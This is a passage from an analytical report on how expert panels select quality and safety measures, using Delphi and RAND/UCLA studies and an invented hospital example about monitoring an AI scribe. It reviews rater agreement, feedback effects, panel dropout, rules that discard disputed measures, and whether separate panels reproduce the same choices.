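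Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much higher agreement on a related task. They tested VERA-MH, an automated evaluation of how chatbots treat users at risk of suicide. Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH, paid for the study. All ten authors work for the company and hold equity in it. The six clinicians who did the rating were also its employees.

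The researchers had AI models play ten imaginary users, with different levels of suicide risk and openness, in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians independently rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.82. All three agreed on 336 of the 450 judgements, or 75%.

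The two studies differ in several ways besides the rubric:

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 360 single responses | 90 conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Topics | Ten kinds of risk, from suicide to ADHD | Suicide risk |
| Raters | Three psychiatrists, who rated everything | Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists from one company, three per conversation |
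| Rubric | Eight factors rated 1 to 5, with a general description of each point | Five dimensions in four categories, which follow from a form with 30 specific items |
| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training and calibration, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Pooled alpha | 0.147 | 0.77 |

Alpha is the better figure to compare because Bentley and colleagues did not report an ICC. In their main calculation, they treated every mismatch between categories as equally serious. They also ran one version that gave larger disagreements more weight and another that allowed for ratings that followed automatically from an earlier one. These checks gave values between 0.76 and 0.81, so the choice of formula probably explains little of the gap.

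The material being rated may explain more of the difference in agreement. The clinicians' ratings of the VERA-MH conversations ranged from best practice (31%) to high potential for harm (24%), and agreement statistics tend to be higher when cases differ that much. Agreement can also change with the AI system under review. The psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries more for GPT-5 than for any other model. The VERA-MH clinicians were most consistent on GPT-4o, though the intervals for the three chatbots overlapped. A hospital should therefore check again that its reviewers agree if its vendor replaces the underlying model.

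The rubrics also left different decisions to the raters. VERA-MH puts a chatbot that never mentions being an AI in the category "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Its developers set that rule when they wrote the rubric, using clinical guidelines, earlier research and public comments, and the clinicians applied it. The psychiatrists had no such rule for an otherwise acceptable response, so A and C each made their own.

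An alpha of 0.77 is therefore evidence that trained colleagues can apply these rules consistently, but they might not have chosen the same rules. Panelists who choose measures are more like the people who wrote the rubric, so they should expect the arguments that the clinicians avoided by having a rubric to follow.

Clinicians still sometimes disagreed sharply when using the detailed form. In the most common type of disagreement, one clinician rated a conversation as best practice and the other rated it as having high potential for harm. This accounted for 27.5% of the 229 disagreements between pairs, or about 5% of all pairs. One item on the form can move a conversation from the best category to the worst, so two people who differ on a detail can give opposite ratings. Bentley and colleagues think the definitions could be clearer, especially for guiding users to human care, where clinicians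 disagreed 34% of the time. They also warn that shared training and company culture may have raised agreement, and recommend a test with outside clinicians.

Specific items and practice probably remove much of the disagreement over how to apply a measure, but the studies differed in too many ways to isolate how much of the gap is due to the rubric.

### Why ratings change after feedback

A narrower spread in the second round can have several causes, though organisers tend to welcome it as a sign that the panel has learned something. A panelist may have read a good argument, or may have moved towards the group only to conform. Someone on the seventieth item may be too tired to think and may copy the median from the feedback sheet. The people who disagreed may also have stopped answering.

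Panelists dropping out can produce consensus without anyone changing a rating, as skipped answers can. If two of the four opponents of the signed-drafts measure leave, its support rises from 56% to 71%, enough to pass a 70% rule.

MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues (2018), in *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, asked participants why they changed their ratings. The participants were patients and health professionals choosing outcomes that every trial of treatments for localised prostate cancer should report. Of the 158 who completed both rounds, 146 changed at least one score, and 110 of them gave a reason. About half (51%) mentioned having had time to reflect, and 33% mentioned other people's scores.

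Panelists would have had time to reflect even without feedback. A panelist who writes "I saw that others rated it higher" may have learned of an overlooked point or may have conformed. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues offer a more favourable explanation than conformity in *'Vicarious thinking' was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*. In three surveys on cancer outcomes, they found that participants often changed scores after considering an outcome from someone else's point of view, and that feedback encouraged this. On the hospital's panel, an engineer might raise a rating after seeing how much patients care about a measure. However, these findings rely on participants' own accounts, and few people would write that they gave in to the majority or were tired.

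### Experiments with different kinds of feedback

In the prostate cancer trial, MacLennan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of feedback between rounds. Some saw only the scores of their own group (patients or professionals), some saw both groups' scores separately, and some saw them combined. The researchers then counted how often patients and professionals made the same decision to keep or drop an outcome:

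| Feedback | Agreement before feedback | Agreement after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Own group only | 91% | 92% |
| Both groups, shown separately | 90% | 90% |
| Both groups, combined | 84% | 87% |

The kind of feedback made little difference. The researchers point out that patients and professionals agreed so well at the start that feedback had little left to change. (The abstract gives 84% for combined feedback after the second round, which matches the first-round figure in the text.)

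Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, found a clearer effect in surveys on colorectal cancer surgery, oesophageal cancer surgery and breast reconstruction. After the second round, patients and professionals agreed on 65% to 82% of items if they had seen only their own group's scores, and on 74% to 94% if they had seen both groups' scores separately. MacLennan and colleagues note that the effect was larger in the two cancer surveys, where patients and professionals had initially agreed on 67% of items, than in the breast survey, where they had initially agreed on 91%.

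Participants changed about as many ratings with either kind of feedback, and by about as much, but the feedback seems to have affected the direction of the changes. Between 3% and 22% of items passed the rule with one kind and failed it with the other, though some of those differences may be due to chance because the groups were small. Even so, a hospital whose doctors and patients disagree in the first round has good reason to show everyone both sets of ratings.

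*Optimising the Delphi survey method during core set development* reports another experiment relevant to conformity, in which researchers told some participants which five items had scored highest in the previous round. There was little difference between these participants and the others in how many went on to prioritise those items. This is only weak evidence against a strong bandwagon effect, because everyone had already seen the median score for each item, so the others could also tell which ones were popular.

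None of these trials included a group that rated the items twice without feedback. Such a group would show how much ratings change simply because people answer again. Until someone makes that comparison for a panel on AI safety measures, a narrower spread in the second round is weak evidence that the discussion worked.

### Who is left in the final round

With each extra round, more participants may drop out. *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus* describes a trial in which 222 parents, health workers and researchers prioritised outcomes for studies of neonatal encephalopathy, a disorder of brain function in newborn babies. Half were randomly assigned to a conventional three-round survey, and 54% of them completed all three rounds. The others used a real-time Delphi, a single survey that shows participants the group's responses while they take it, and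 83% completed it.

The two methods gave different results for 26 of the 92 outcomes (28%). Participants in the real-time version were less likely to change a score after seeing what others thought. The differences in results could come from feedback, from people leaving the panel, or from chance differences between the groups. A shorter process keeps more of the panel, but panelists may reconsider their scores less.

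Gargon, Crew and colleagues (2019), in *Higher number of items associated with significantly lower response rates*, analysed 31 Delphi studies and found lower second-round response rates in those with more items or larger panels. The studies also differed in other ways, so the analysis could not show that shortening a list would keep people on the panel. The finding is still a reason for the hospital to remove duplicates before it asks anyone to rate fifty measures on three criteria.

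People who drop out sometimes hold similar opinions to those who stay. In the prostate cancer survey, 13 participants who dropped out after the first round had given an average score of 6.0, compared with 5.8 for those who stayed. But similar averages across 79 outcomes could hide strong disagreement on two or three of them. Organisers can check for this by comparing the two groups' first-round ratings on each item. They can then calculate the change between rounds using only the panelists who answered both times.

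### A panel on AI ethics that did not converge

The Delphi study in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* did not produce the agreement on what to do about AI that Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023) expected. They ran three online rounds between October 2019 and October 2020 for SHERPA, an EU-funded research project. They invited 231 experts and received 41, 26 and 43 usable responses in the three rounds.

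In the first round, the experts named the most important ethical problems and suggested remedies. Lack of transparency came up 19 times, and privacy and discrimination came up 17 times each. In the second round, they rated the problems and scored 52 possible remedies for desirability, feasibility and probability. The researchers averaged those three scores and kept the top 15. In the third round, each expert picked up to three of the 15 for immediate action.

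The experts broadly agreed on the problems but had no clear favourite among the remedies. Systematic testing of AI systems came first with 16 votes from 43 experts, followed by guidelines and toolkits for developers with 13. Even supporters of testing disagreed about who should carry it out, and their suggestions included "global experts", "Europe" and "industries". No proposal for legislation had reached the top 15, which surprised the researchers because governments were debating AI laws at the time.

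Stahl and colleagues suggest that "AI" was too broad a subject, since the term covers many technologies that raise different problems. If so, the experts had different systems and settings in mind, and a narrower question might have brought them closer together. Stahl and colleagues also argue that the remedies depend on one another. A law may rely on a technical standard, for example, so it makes little sense to choose between them.

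The way the researchers asked the questions probably contributed. Averaging desirability with probability lowers the score of a remedy that experts want but do not expect to see, which may have happened to some of the laws. The limit of three choices also scatters votes. If all 43 experts had thought the 15 remedies equally urgent, each remedy would have received about eight of the 117 votes. The actual totals ranged from 4 to 16.

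The study also provides little evidence on whether feedback changes minds, because the experts answered a different question in each round and never rated the same item twice. At least 17 of the 43 people in the last round had not given a usable response in the second. The ethics committee had required anonymous data, so the researchers could not track individuals between rounds. The hospital can check whether its panelists change their minds by giving each one a code number and asking everyone to rate the same measures again.

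## What happens when disputed measures are discarded

A discard rule drops a measure that the RAND/UCLA method would only call uncertain, along with one that almost everyone rated 2. None of the AI projects described above states such a rule, so the evidence on its effects comes from panels that chose measures of health-care quality, usually called quality indicators.

### How "uncertain" becomes "rejected"

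Methods sections usually describe the change in a line or two. *Quality management* describes how experts in Kenya rated 310 indicators for validity and feasibility. They called an indicator invalid if its median rating was below 7, or if at least 30% of ratings were in the bottom third of the scale and at least 30% were in the top third. An indicator that two thirds of the experts rated 9 and one third rated 3 would therefore be called invalid, as would one that everybody rated 2.

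Other researchers keep the RAND/UCLA label "uncertain" for disputed measures but still discard them. *Development of quality indicators of transfer and transition* concerns young people with heart defects who are moving to adult care. The researchers reworded uncertain indicators to make them clearer, but the final set includes only indicators with a high median and no disagreement. Indicators that were still uncertain after the last vote were therefore excluded along with the inappropriate ones.

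Merging the uncertain and inappropriate classes can greatly change a result. HMP Global Learning Network reports that about half of non-emergency procedures to open narrowed heart arteries were appropriate, 38% were uncertain and 12% were inappropriate. Counting the uncertain procedures as inappropriate would raise the apparent share of bad decisions from 12% to 50%.

Some panels keep disputed indicators for further discussion. A Swiss home-care panel, described in *Selecting home care quality indicators based on the Resident Assessment Instrument-Home Care*, sorted its indicators into selected, discarded and uncertain, then discussed and rated only the uncertain ones again. In *Selecting indicators for the measurement of low-value care using German claims data*, German researchers classed some indicators as appropriate "with disagreement", then revised and discussed them in online meetings.

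*Measuring the Quality of Care for Older Adults With Multimorbidity* shows how much this second look can matter. In the first stage, the panel accepted 23 indicators, rejected six and gave mixed ratings to another 22. It accepted seven of those 22 in the second stage, after the researchers had refined them. It also dropped five that it had accepted earlier, because they overlapped with better ones, and ended with 25. Discarding every indicator with mixed ratings after the first stage would have removed seven of the final 25. Panelists may have agreed that some of the 22 were middling, so the example shows the effect of discarding unsettled indicators in general, not just disputed ones.

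### The case for discarding

The best argument for a discard rule is that weak measures are expensive and common. The *Measurement Systems White Paper* from NQF, an American organisation that endorses quality measures, cites an estimate of $15.4 billion for collecting data on these measures, excluding development costs. It adds that measurement can distract doctors and hospitals from improving what isn't measured.

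MacLean, Kerr and Qaseem (2018), in *Time out*, reported on the validity of 86 measures of American doctors' performance in outpatient internal medicine. According to PSQH's *Study Questions Effectiveness of Performance Measures*, a committee rated each measure on importance, appropriateness, clinical evidence, specifications, and feasibility and applicability. The committee found 32 valid, 30 not valid and 24 of uncertain validity. All 86 were on the 2017 list for a national payment programme. If the programme had required clear support for each measure from the start, it would have had 54 fewer to collect.

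With a shorter list, the hospital can also give each remaining measure more attention. It can maintain only ten measures, so keeping a disputed one means leaving out one that the whole panel wants.

Discarding disputed measures should also reduce resistance to the final list, although none of the panels described here tested whether it did. The four opponents of the signed-drafts measure, for example, may include doctors whose signatures it counts. Doctors who don't believe in the figure can easily defeat it by changing one word in every draft.

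Finally, a discard rule gives organisers a reason to clarify their definitions before the last vote, and anyone who wants to keep a disputed indicator has to help. In *The development of quality indicators*, a paper on severe bleeding after childbirth, the panel checked whether poor wording explained widely spread ratings.

These arguments support discarding some disputed measures more than others. Dropping the signed-drafts measure, for example, would save very little money. The argument about definitions stops applying once the panel has agreed on a measure's wording but still disagrees about the measure. The hospital can later add a measure it left out by mistake, but only if someone remembers that it was a candidate.

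### When the rule makes a difference

Early RAND panels give an idea of how many items a discard rule could affect. Park, Fink and colleagues (1986) reported in *Physician ratings of appropriate indications for six medical and surgical procedures* that, excluding one procedure with unusual results, panelists still disagreed on 11% to 29% of the indications after discussion. Those panelists rated treatments, and panels that rate measures may disagree more or less often.

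Many disputed measures would fail an ordinary cut-off anyway. How many more a discard rule removes depends on whether the cut-off uses the mean or the median, because a high mean limits the spread of ratings more than a high median does.

Some algebra shows the limit. Every rating x lies between 1 and 9, so (9 − x)(x − 1) can't be negative, which means that x² is at most 10x − 9. If m is the panel's mean rating, the average of x² is therefore at most 10m − 9. The variance is the average of x² minus m², so

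variance ≤ 10m − 9 − m² = (9 − m)(m − 1)

(This variance divides by the number of panelists.) The ratings reach the limit only if every panelist gives either a 1 or a 9.

| Mean rating | Largest possible variance | Largest possible standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 12 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 8.5 | 3.75 | 1.9 |

A variance of 12 leaves hardly any room for disagreement on a small panel. With nine panelists, a mean of 7 requires a total of 63 points. Three low raters can contribute at most 9 points between them, so the other six must all give a 9. The only ratings with a mean of at least 7 that show disagreement on the count test are 3, 3, 3, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 and 9. The IPRAS test with interpolation finds no disagreement on any nine-member panel with a mean that high. A discard rule therefore adds almost nothing to a mean cut-off of 7, and nothing to the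 stricter rule that allows at most 15% of ratings in the bottom third.

Without a discard rule, a median cut-off can let through measures that nearly half the panel considers worthless. If four panelists give a 1 and five give a 9, the median is 9, the highest possible score, even though the variance is 15.8, almost the largest possible on the scale. The mean is only 5.4, so the measure would fail a mean cut-off, as measure A did.

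*Quality indicators for multiple sclerosis* describes a panel whose only criterion for keeping an indicator was a median rating of at least 7. The panel kept 76 of 86 indicators, but the medians don't show how many of the 76 some panelists strongly opposed. A rule for discarding disputed indicators could have shortened the list, or at least identified the indicators likely to meet resistance.

### What happened to the undecided measures in a surgical safety study

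A European study shows what can happen when a panel uses separate rules for accepting and rejecting measures. For *Moving towards a core measures set for patient safety in perioperative care* (2024), Dinis-Teixeira, Nunes and colleagues asked experts to choose safety measures for the period before, during and after an operation. The project, SAFEST, started with 247 measures from published reviews. Doctors, nurses, patients and others rated each measure's importance and feasibility from 1 to 9 in two online rounds.

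To be included, a measure needed at least 75% of ratings in 7–9 and at most 15% in 1–3, for both importance and feasibility. Exclusion required the reverse, with at least 75% of ratings in 1–3 and at most 15% in 7–9. In the second round, 33 of 212 measures met the rule for inclusion. The panel excluded no measures in either round. Over both rounds, 85 measures reached consensus for inclusion and 164 did not.

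The panel did not reject any measures, so if the organisers had treated "no consensus" as "no", they would have discarded 164 measures that the experts had not agreed to exclude. But the lack of exclusions isn't strong evidence that the experts wanted those measures, because a rating of 4 did not count towards exclusion. A 4 for importance meant "slightly important, but not critical", and a 4 for feasibility meant that a measure was possible to collect but with important difficulties. The candidates also came from published work, so somebody had already thought each of them worth measuring.

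The panel had already agreed that many of the undecided measures were important. *Core Measure Set for Patient Safety in Perioperative Care*, the follow-up report by Nunes, Teixeira and colleagues (2026), explains that if a measure had reached consensus on one score and drawn no comments, the experts re-rated only the other score. By this report's count, they rated 211 measures in the second round, but only 126 of them for importance. The other 85, or two fifths, were included only because the panel had not agreed that hospitals could collect them.

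The rule also changed what the list was about. These are the measures that reached consensus in each period:

| Period | Candidates | Reached consensus | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 32 | 13 | 40.6% |
| During the operation | 36 | 24 | 66.7% |
| After the operation | 123 | 25 | 20.3% |
| More than one period | 56 | 23 | 41.1% |

Half of the candidate measures covered what happens after an operation, but only 29% of the measures that reached consensus did. The share covering what happens during an operation rose from 15% to 28%. Part of this shift may be reasonable, since the longest section of a list often contains the most near-duplicates.

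Patients and professionals also differed on some of the measures. Patients gave fear associated with pain an average importance of 8.40, while professionals gave it 6.49. For chronic pain the averages were 8.00 and 6.43. Professionals rated adequate staffing higher than patients did, at 7.72 against 6.40. Only about a tenth of the panel were patients, so their averages are imprecise, and they could not have secured a measure's inclusion by themselves.

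In May 2023, the organisers held a two-and-a-half-hour online conference to reconsider 25 undecided measures, which had consensus on importance but not on feasibility. They chose measures that every patient had rated highly important, or that at least 80% of patients had rated highly important and at least 60% of the panel considered feasible. Small groups looked for ways to collect each measure, such as compulsory fields in electronic records or online patient surveys, and then scored its importance regardless of feasibility.

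By this second report's count, 84 measures had already reached consensus, and the conference added 10 of the 25. Experts worried that hospitals could not manage 94 measures, so the researchers merged similar ones and ended with 76. The conference did not discuss the other undecided measures, of which there were about 140. Its results can't show how many of those deserved a place, because the organisers had selected the 25 for their strong support among patients.

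No patients attended the conference, although its purpose was to reconsider measures that patients valued. Of the final 76 measures, 36 cover what a hospital has in place (such as a written protocol for major bleeding), 18 cover what staff do, and 22 cover what happens to patients. None covers emotional wellbeing, social functioning or quality of life. Nunes and colleagues suggest that having more patients on the panel might have changed this, and advise hospitals to add measures that patients prioritise.

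### How a whole kind of harm can disappear

A discard rule can do more damage if the disputes all concern the same subject. Suppose the hospital's panel of nine rates 20 candidate measures for its AI scribe. They cover four kinds of harm, and the hospital keeps a measure if its median importance is at least 7 and the count test finds no disagreement. These are invented results:

| Kind of harm | Candidates | Median below 7 | Median of at least 7, but disputed | Kept |
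|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in drafts | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Breaches of privacy | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Worse notes for some groups of patients | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Doctors failing to check drafts | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 5 | 12 |

The median alone would have kept 17 measures and all four kinds of harm. With the discard rule, the hospital keeps 12 measures, and none of them concerns whether doctors check the drafts. These were the ratings of the four measures on that subject:

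| Candidate measure | Ratings of importance | Median | Panelists in 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts signed without changes | 1, 1, 2, 2, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Drafts signed within ten seconds | 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Deliberately planted errors that doctors miss | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Doctors who cannot recall a visit without the note | 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 5 |

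A majority of the panel strongly supports each of the four measures, but each one fails the same test. Suppose the same three panelists are among the low raters every time because they believe that checking a note is the doctor's own responsibility and that the hospital should not monitor it. Their one objection then counts against all four measures, and the subject is dropped even though nobody on the panel voted to leave it out.

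An objection based on values or missing expertise tends to apply to every measure of the same subject, so disputes tend to cluster by subject. If the five disputed measures had been scattered at random among the 20, the probability that they would include all four on checking drafts would be about 1 in 970. Discarding five measures at random would usually shorten the list without removing any subject entirely.

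A panel's disputes can cluster around one issue. In *The management of iron deficiency in inflammatory bowel disease*, a panel of 16 still disagreed on 12% of items after the second round, largely because its members held different views on low-dose intravenous iron for patients with anaemia.

Disagreement can also vary greatly between subjects. Park, Fink and colleagues (1989), in *Physician ratings of appropriate indications for three procedures*, compared panel ratings with about 4,500 patients' records. They dropped the highest and lowest of nine ratings and counted disagreement if at least one of the remaining seven was in the bottom third of the scale and at least one was in the top third. By this loose test, panelists disagreed about the reasons for 5% of the heart-artery examinations, 25% of the endoscopies and 32% of the operations to clear a neck artery. If the three procedures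 had been three kinds of harm on a list of safety measures, a rule that discards disputed measures would have removed a much larger share of the measures for the third harm than for the first.

Neither study used a discard rule to choose measures, so they support only the first half of the argument, that disputes can cluster. The Kenyan panel did use one, and its experts checked afterwards that the remaining indicators still covered all twelve areas of the national quality model. It had started with 310 indicators, so most areas probably had plenty to spare, whereas a list of 20 could much more easily lose every measure for an area.

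A subject can also disappear from the final set without any dispute. The multiple sclerosis panel had only one indicator for pneumonia, and when that indicator's median rating fell below 7, nothing on pneumonia remained. Discarding disputed measures adds to this risk by removing measures that most panelists want.

In the example, the hospital would still count errors in drafts. If the scribe became more accurate while doctors gradually stopped reading its drafts, the error count would fall, and nobody would notice that the last check was gone until a serious error got through. Someone who later read the list of 12 measures could not tell whether the panel had judged this danger unimportant or had disagreed about it.

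### Whether discarding favours familiar, easily measured harms

Critics could argue that consensus rules select what is easy to count and what everyone already knows about. The evidence for the first claim is better than for the second.

In the surgical study, measures of what a hospital has in place generally reached consensus most often, and measures reached consensus on importance more often than on feasibility. Someone can check in a few minutes whether a hospital has a written protocol, but measuring recovery means asking patients weeks later, and experts are right that this is harder. In a field test in European intensive care units, *Quality indicators for patients with traumatic brain injury* found more than 98% of the data available for indicators of hospital structure, but only 28% for quality-of-life scores at six months, because researchers had lost touch with patients. The other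 patient outcomes in that test had good data, so measures close to patient harm aren't always hard to collect.

*Prioritizing suicide prevention guideline recommendations in specialist mental healthcare* (Setkowski, van Balkom and colleagues, 2020) is a more extreme case. In that study, 90 people in the Netherlands and Belgium rated 11 indicators from 1 to 5 for relevance to preventing suicide and for whether institutions could influence them. An indicator passed a criterion if its median rating was at least 4 and more than 70% of its ratings were 4 or 5. Five passed both. Six data analysts then rated how feasible each indicator was to extract from existing systems, and only early follow-up after discharge passed.

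Screening patients for suicidal thoughts was one of the measures discarded. Among patient representatives and people with experience of suicidal behaviour, 91% considered it relevant, compared with 68% of health professionals and 64% of suicide experts. It passed with 73% across the whole panel, but only one of the six analysts then considered it feasible. Two analysts supported safety plans, which 84% of the panel considered relevant.

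Setkowski and colleagues planned to use the prioritised recommendations for monitoring. A strict rule would have left Dutch institutions with a single indicator, chosen largely on six people's opinions about their current software. *Developing quality indicators for the care of patients with musculoskeletal injuries* gives a good reason for such a decision. Under its protocol, the final panel should not treat feasibility as a priority, because an indicator that is hard to collect today may become easy to collect once the law requires it.

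But panels don't always prefer indicators that are easy to measure. In *Development of AWaRe-Based Quality Indicators to Assess the Appropriateness of Antibiotic Prescribing*, South African experts rated 89 indicators. They turned down 11 that were appropriate but not feasible for lack of data, and nine that were feasible but not appropriate.

All of this evidence concerns rules that require a high feasibility score, so it doesn't directly show what happens when panelists disagree about importance. A discard rule that applies only to importance might not favor easily measured harms. The hospital's signed-drafts measure, for example, is very easy to collect but still disputed.

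The claim about familiar harms rests mostly on inference. Panelists who know little about a new kind of harm may disagree about how much it matters, and a discard rule would then remove measures of it. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about AI risks without a historical record than about those with one, and the three psychiatrists disagreed more over responses about suicide than over those about ADHD. The second finding suggests serious harms can be disputed even when they are familiar. Experts did not choose measures in either study.

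The Dutch study is a small counterexample, because its panel did not prioritise evidence-based medication or psychotherapy, two of the most familiar treatments on the list. Setkowski and colleagues suggest that participants may have seen less need to promote treatments that were already routine.

To test this directly, an organisation would have to collect both its retained and its disputed measures for a few years, then compare how well each group predicted harm. None of the panels described here has published such a comparison. The SAFEST project plans to try out some of the measures from its final set in ten hospitals. That trial can show whether those measures work in practice, but not whether any of the roughly 140 that the conference never discussed would have worked better.

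## Whether another panel would choose the same measures

In the hospital's invented example, a discard rule removed all four measures of whether doctors check their drafts. Two of the four had only three opponents, the fewest that count as disagreement on a panel of nine. If one of those three had been too busy to join and a supporter had come instead, the hospital would have kept both measures.

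### The luck of the draw

Some arithmetic shows how much can depend on who joins. Suppose every expert the hospital could invite would rate a certain measure either high (7 to 9) or low (1 to 3), and a share p of them would rate it low. The hospital draws nine experts at random. The chance that exactly k of them rate the measure low is

P(k) = C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of nine. The count test needs at least three ratings at each end of the scale, so it finds disagreement when k is 3, 4, 5 or 6. If one fifth of all experts would rate the measure low, those four chances are 17.6%, 6.6%, 1.7% and 0.3%, or about 26% in total. If one third would rate it low, the total is about 61%.

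A panel of 15 needs five ratings at each end, so k must be between 5 and 10. The last two columns show how often a panel of nine would keep the measure if the hospital required a median of at least 7, first without a discard rule and then with one.

| Share of all experts who would rate it low | Disagreement, panel of 9 | Disagreement, panel of 15 | Panel of 9 keeps it on the median alone | Panel of 9 keeps it with a discard rule |
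|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5% | 1% | Over 99% | 95% |
| One fifth | 26% | 16% | 98% | 74% |
| One third | 61% | 59% | 86% | 38% |
| One half | 82% | 88% | 50% | 9% |

If four fifths of experts want a measure, two separately drawn panels of nine would reach different decisions about it 4% of the time using the median alone, and 39% of the time with the discard rule. If two thirds want it, the figures are 25% and 47%. The discard rule makes the result depend much more on which experts are drawn, because three people can trigger it, while it takes five to pull down the median.

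A larger panel represents the whole profession better, but the result for a measure that one third of experts oppose can still depend on who is chosen. Disagreement on a panel of 15 requires five ratings at each end, and five is exactly one third of 15. The chance of disagreement also depends on where that limit is set. If four ratings at each end were enough, the chance would be 35% for the measure with one fifth of experts opposed and 79% for the one with a third opposed.

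Luck in who is selected can also determine whether a panel disputes every measure of a subject. Suppose one third of experts object to any monitoring of doctors and would rate all four measures of draft checking low. The panel would then dispute all four in 61% of random draws of its members. If the objections to each measure were unrelated, it would dispute all four in only 14% of draws.

Real panels differ from this calculation. Some experts would choose a rating from 4 to 6 instead of a high one, which makes disagreement less likely. Discussion can change ratings before the final vote. Organisers also reserve seats for particular professions instead of drawing names at random, and this can affect the result more than chance does. If every doctor opposed a measure and everyone else supported it, a nine-member panel would find disagreement with three doctors but not with two.

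The hospital doesn't know the true share of opponents among all experts either. With three low ratings out of nine, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 7% to 70%.

### Panels that rated the same list

A few researchers have tested this by giving several panels the same items. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, set up three nine-member RAND/UCLA panels for each of two procedures, hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart). Specialist societies nominated the experts, and the researchers chose each panel by stratified random sampling, so the panels had a similar mix of specialities.

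They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The last column below gives the chance agreement calculated from the published figures.

| Verdict | Agreement between panels | Three-way kappa | Implied chance agreement |
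|---|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure inappropriate, or not | 94% to 96% | 0.52 | About 90% |
| Heart procedure necessary, or not | 92% to 93% | 0.83 | About 55% |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate, or not | 70% to 88% | 0.51 | About 54% |

The 95% agreement on inappropriate heart procedures is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because panels evidently called few cases inappropriate. They would have matched on most cases even if each had picked its few at random. Allowing for chance, they agreed much better on which procedures were necessary. This is mildly encouraging for the hospital, since choosing ten essential measures is more like picking out necessary procedures than inappropriate ones.

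Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to real patients. The proportion of procedures classed as inappropriate varied by 100% between panels, which presumably means the highest figure was twice the lowest. The proportion classed as necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that the criteria could help compare groups of patients but should not by themselves determine an individual's care.

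Those panels rated treatments with a good deal of clinical research behind them. *Conducting Online Expert panels* (2011) is closer to choosing measures, because its panels picked items from a list by importance. The study team assigned 119 experts to four online panels of 19 to 40 people, balanced between researchers and practitioners. The experts rated 11 features that might define "continuous quality improvement", a loosely used term in health care. A feature passed if more than two thirds of a panel rated it above 3 on a five-point scale.

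In the final round, all four panels agreed on only five of the 11 features, accepting three and rejecting two. Kappa across the four panels was 0.36. Agreement was somewhat better between the two larger panels (0.38) than between the two smaller ones (0.24).

Members of each panel agreed more with one another after discussion, with the spread of ratings falling in 36 of 43 comparisons. But the panels did not move closer to each other, giving the same verdict on seven features before the discussion and five after it. With so few features, the drop may be due to chance, but a hospital clearly can't take a narrower spread in its own second round as a sign that another panel would agree.

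Two similar panels can reach different results before any discussion. In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels of 25, balanced by profession. Both panels rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines, and a statement passed if at least 75% of the panel agreed with it. In the first round, 20 statements passed in one panel and 13 in the other, so the panels disagreed on at least seven. Their mean ratings were only a third of a point apart on a five-point scale (4.24 and 3.90). Many statements must have been close enough to the cut-off for a small difference in strictness to change the result.

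### How many panelists it takes

Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, studied panel size without recruiting new panels. They took the first-round ratings from three large surveys, with 175, 333 and 553 participants, and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. For each sample they counted how many items had the same median as in the full survey:

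| Sample size | Items with the same median as the full survey |
|---|---|
| 20 | 67% |
| 40 | 76% |
| 60 | 81% |
| 80 | 84% |
| 200 | 90% |

They recommend at least 60 to 80 participants for a survey of several groups and suggest that 20 to 30 may be enough for a single group. Their smallest sample was more than twice the size of a typical RAND/UCLA panel, so a panel of nine would probably match even fewer medians. However, they count a median that moves from 8 to 9 as a mismatch, even though the hospital would keep the measure either way.

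On average, about 68% of items reached consensus under the 70% and 15% rule, and this share was almost the same at every sample size. Lists from small samples varied more in length but were not systematically shorter or longer. An organiser who gets a list of the expected length therefore can't conclude that it contains the expected measures.

A panel of 60 would give a more stable result, but it is too large for a useful discussion. The hospital could instead recruit 40 people online, divide them at random into two panels with separate discussions, and compare the lists. The protocol for *Quality Indicators for Transition from Pediatric to Adult Care* describes a plan for a similar check, in which two panels will rate the same categories of indicator and the researchers will measure how well the results replicate. Measures that both panels choose are safer to adopt, and those that only one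 panel chooses are worth reviewing before the hospital spends money on them.

### Panels with different professions

Some differences between panels come from the choice of professions, and recruiting more people from the same professions won't remove them. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier study by Coulter and others of two panels on spinal manipulation for low back pain, one drawn from several disciplines and the other from a single speciality. Experts who used the treatment tended to rate it appropriate for more conditions than experts who did not.

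A panel choosing measures for an AI scribe could split in a similar way. Engineers who build monitoring software may be keener on automatic counts than the doctors whose work the software would count. Two panels of mostly engineers could agree closely with each other but differ from a panel of doctors.

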